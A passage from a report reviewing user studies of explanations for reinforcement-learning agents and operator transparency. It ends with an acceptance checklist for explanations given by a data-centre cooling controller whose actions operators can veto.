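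Predictions varied so much between situations that no type of explanation was best in all of them, and no group improved with practice. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some participants with both tried to use everything they had seen, while those with neither could rely on a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

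People given both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. That delay could be acceptable for an investigator, but not for an operator who has 60 seconds to veto an action.

### Software engineers using XRL-DINE

Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE, the dashboard that combines reward components with a selection of notable decisions, with 54 software engineers. In an online questionnaire, participants used it to answer eight multiple-choice questions about 21 steps of the simulated web application SWIM. The questions covered why the system was in a certain state, why it chose one action over another, and which goals it was pursuing.

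| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% on average, and 61% to 94% for individual questions |
| Expected from guessing | 21% |
| Average time per question | 1 minute 17 seconds |
| Ratings of usefulness | 64% positive, 15% negative |
| Ratings of ease of use | 53% positive, 28% negative |

A third of the participants answered every question correctly. Accuracy was lowest, at 72%, for the questions about why the system made one decision instead of another and how certain it was. Only 22 participants passed all the control questions about the instructions, and they averaged 82%.

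The study had no group without the dashboard. Metzger and colleagues considered such a comparison unfair because those participants could only have guessed. But people with a plain timeline of readings and actions might have done better than guessing, and the study can't separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of seeing the data. 82% of the participants were students or researchers, and only 11% worked in industry.

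The average time would be short enough for a developer, but it is longer than the cooling operator's whole veto window, although it includes reading the question and submitting the answer.

### Adding a second explanation

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tested whether a summary of an agent's most important moments adds anything to reward bars. After screening, 127 participants remained for a driving simulation and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants saw either important or randomly sampled moments, with or without reward bars, and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane.

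The reward bars significantly improved the answers in both environments. Selecting important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and combining this selection with reward bars was not significantly better than showing the bars with randomly sampled moments. The combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were close in strength. For a driving agent rewarded with 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were correct with the combination and 44% with bars and random moments, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Septon and colleagues also note that the task may have favored reward bars because it asked about the preferences that the bars display.

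Amitai and colleagues tested reward bars with COViz videos, which show the chosen action and the alternative side by side. They analysed answers from 115 of the 147 people recruited for one study and 49 of the 50 recruited for another. Each person in the larger study saw one type of explanation, while everyone in the smaller study saw all three types that explained single decisions.

| Explanation | Correct answers, larger study | Correct answers, smaller study |
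|---|---|---|
| Summary without explanations | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Practice could have contributed to this in the smaller study, where the combination always came last, but not in the larger one. In both studies, the combined display showed reward bars for the chosen action and the alternative, while the bars-only display showed them only for the chosen action. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra bars instead of the videos.

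People did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the smaller study, 53% ranked the combination last and 57% ranked the videos first. In the larger study, the plain summary had the highest average satisfaction and the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found an even weaker link between opinion and accuracy in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue four goals, one of which was to die quickly, and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

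| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

Only the training video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. The reward forecast did well mainly for the agent whose goal was to die, because that was the only agent with negative rewards. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correspond to their accuracy. The study had no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants found the instructions confusing, so the low scores may be partly due to the survey.

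### Why the results differ

Adding a second explanation significantly improved people's accuracy in the study by Amitai and colleagues, but not overall in the study by Septon and colleagues. Septon and colleagues changed which moments people saw, while Amitai and colleagues added videos of what would have happened after a different action. The reward bars did not show those outcomes, so the videos were more likely to add information. Anderson and colleagues found that combining explanations improved the descriptions people wrote at the end but seemed to interfere with their predictions for some decisions.

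The results for saliency maps also depend on the task. The maps helped a little in the strategy game, where people could see which objects affected each reward component. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people had to infer a long-term goal from a map of what influenced the next action, and they consistently picked the wrong goal.

Reward bars have the most consistent support, but mainly for questions about an agent's priorities, so they are a reasonable choice for a developer checking the cooling controller's energy weight. None of these game studies examined whether a person should approve, veto or ignore an action, which is the operator's main question.

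Games also leave out much of what makes a control room difficult. The agents had no shield, and participants did not have to handle other alarms, take responsibility for equipment or work out what they had authority to do. In the small study of a robot with a shield, the shield did replace some actions, but the participants were not operators either. Lay participants lack the experience that would let a cooling engineer immediately reject an impossible temperature. The same experience may lead an engineer to distrust a sound but unfamiliar strategy, so results from lay people could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about how engineers would perform.

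### Studies closer to real operators

Research on human-machine teams has produced more favourable results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct unmanned vehicles using software that recommended two plans for each mission. Every participant used three levels of transparency, and the study found that greater transparency brought gains. However, the participants only played the role of operators. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which transparency could improve performance and help people adjust their trust without necessarily adding to their workload. Trust did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty.

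*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, finds indications that people perform better when a system gives reasons for its proposals. The effects vary with the task, the type of system, the amount of information and how well the main display integrates it. This is consistent with the overload in the strategy game, where extra information took time away from the decision.

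Evidence from professional operators is recent and mostly qualitative. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. The display highlighted the other aircraft that mattered to each decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

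The controllers used the highlights to find faults. For example, Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a danger to a slower one ahead, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". Falcon's full plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret. The controllers trusted an agent less when it repeated a mistake, and they could distrust an agent whose behaviour was safe and easy to understand if it fell short of their professional standards.

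Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary and do not report the number of participants or any measure of accuracy. Unlike the cooling controller, neither agent uses a learned policy. Still, a test with lay people would miss what these sessions showed, because recognising 12 knots as harmless takes professional knowledge.

*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) finds that controllers continually assess the trustworthiness of colleagues, institutions and tools. It leaves how transparency helps them understand agents to future work. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) reserves its agent's detailed explanations for training and later review, because the developers expect them to burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work.

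### When an explanation makes bad advice convincing

An explanation that makes people accept more proposals may look successful even if they also accept more bad ones. Suppose operators in a constructed test judge 100 good proposals and 20 bad ones:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad proposals accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
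| Correct responses overall | 92 of 120 | 96 of 120 |

The overall score improves, but operators now accept 70% of bad proposals instead of 40%. If one bad proposal can overheat the hall, the explanations have made the system more dangerous. Evaluators therefore have to report results for good and bad proposals separately.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which decision support led to over-reliance, complacency and weaker judgement, even though a person still made the final decision. The paper adds that such research usually focuses on the operator and neglects the person affected. An owner could therefore also test whether a hosting customer can find a wrong temperature in the explanation they receive.

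More transparency can also reduce over-reliance. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust Across Multiple Timescales* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came mainly from the system's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust that came from transparency led to more correct rejections. The effect of transparency may therefore depend on whether an explanation gives people something they can check. An operator who reads "Lowering the cooling, because the inlet is at 22 °C" can notice that another sensor reads 27 °C, whereas "Lowering the cooling is optimal" only encourages acceptance.

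*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) proposes testing whether explanations help people recognise when to intervene in an agent's decisions. For the cooling controller, the test could mix ordinary decisions with cases involving a stuck sensor, a wrong safety model or a mode change. One group of operators would see only the proposed action, a second would also see its explanation, and a third would see the action with an explanation from a different decision. If the third group accepts proposals as readily as the second, operators are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

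### Acceptance checklist

The owner should set the pass marks before testing and have the intended readers take part, under the time limits they will face in service. Good results in other rows can't compensate for failing one.

| Check | Accept if | Failure sign |
|---|---|---|
| State evidence | Changing a cited reading moves the policy's preference in the stated direction | The preference hardly moves, or an uncited reading moves it more |
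| Reward components | They add up to the action value and match the average simulated penalties | A penalty has a positive value, or predicted penalties never occur |
| Safety interventions | Turning the shield off in simulation restores the proposed action | The action stays the same, or changes where the log shows no intervention |
| Operator authority | Every attempt in the drill has the stated result | A veto has no effect, or the wrong role can disable the shield |
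| Usefulness | Readers answer their own questions better than a group without the explanation, and in time | Only their satisfaction improves |
| Bad proposals | Operators reject at least as many as they do without the explanation | They accept more good and bad proposals alike |
| Confidence | Readers are right more often when they feel sure | Their most confident answers are no better than guesses |
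| Changes | The owner repeats the affected tests after every new policy, shield, display or role | The test report names versions that are no longer in use |
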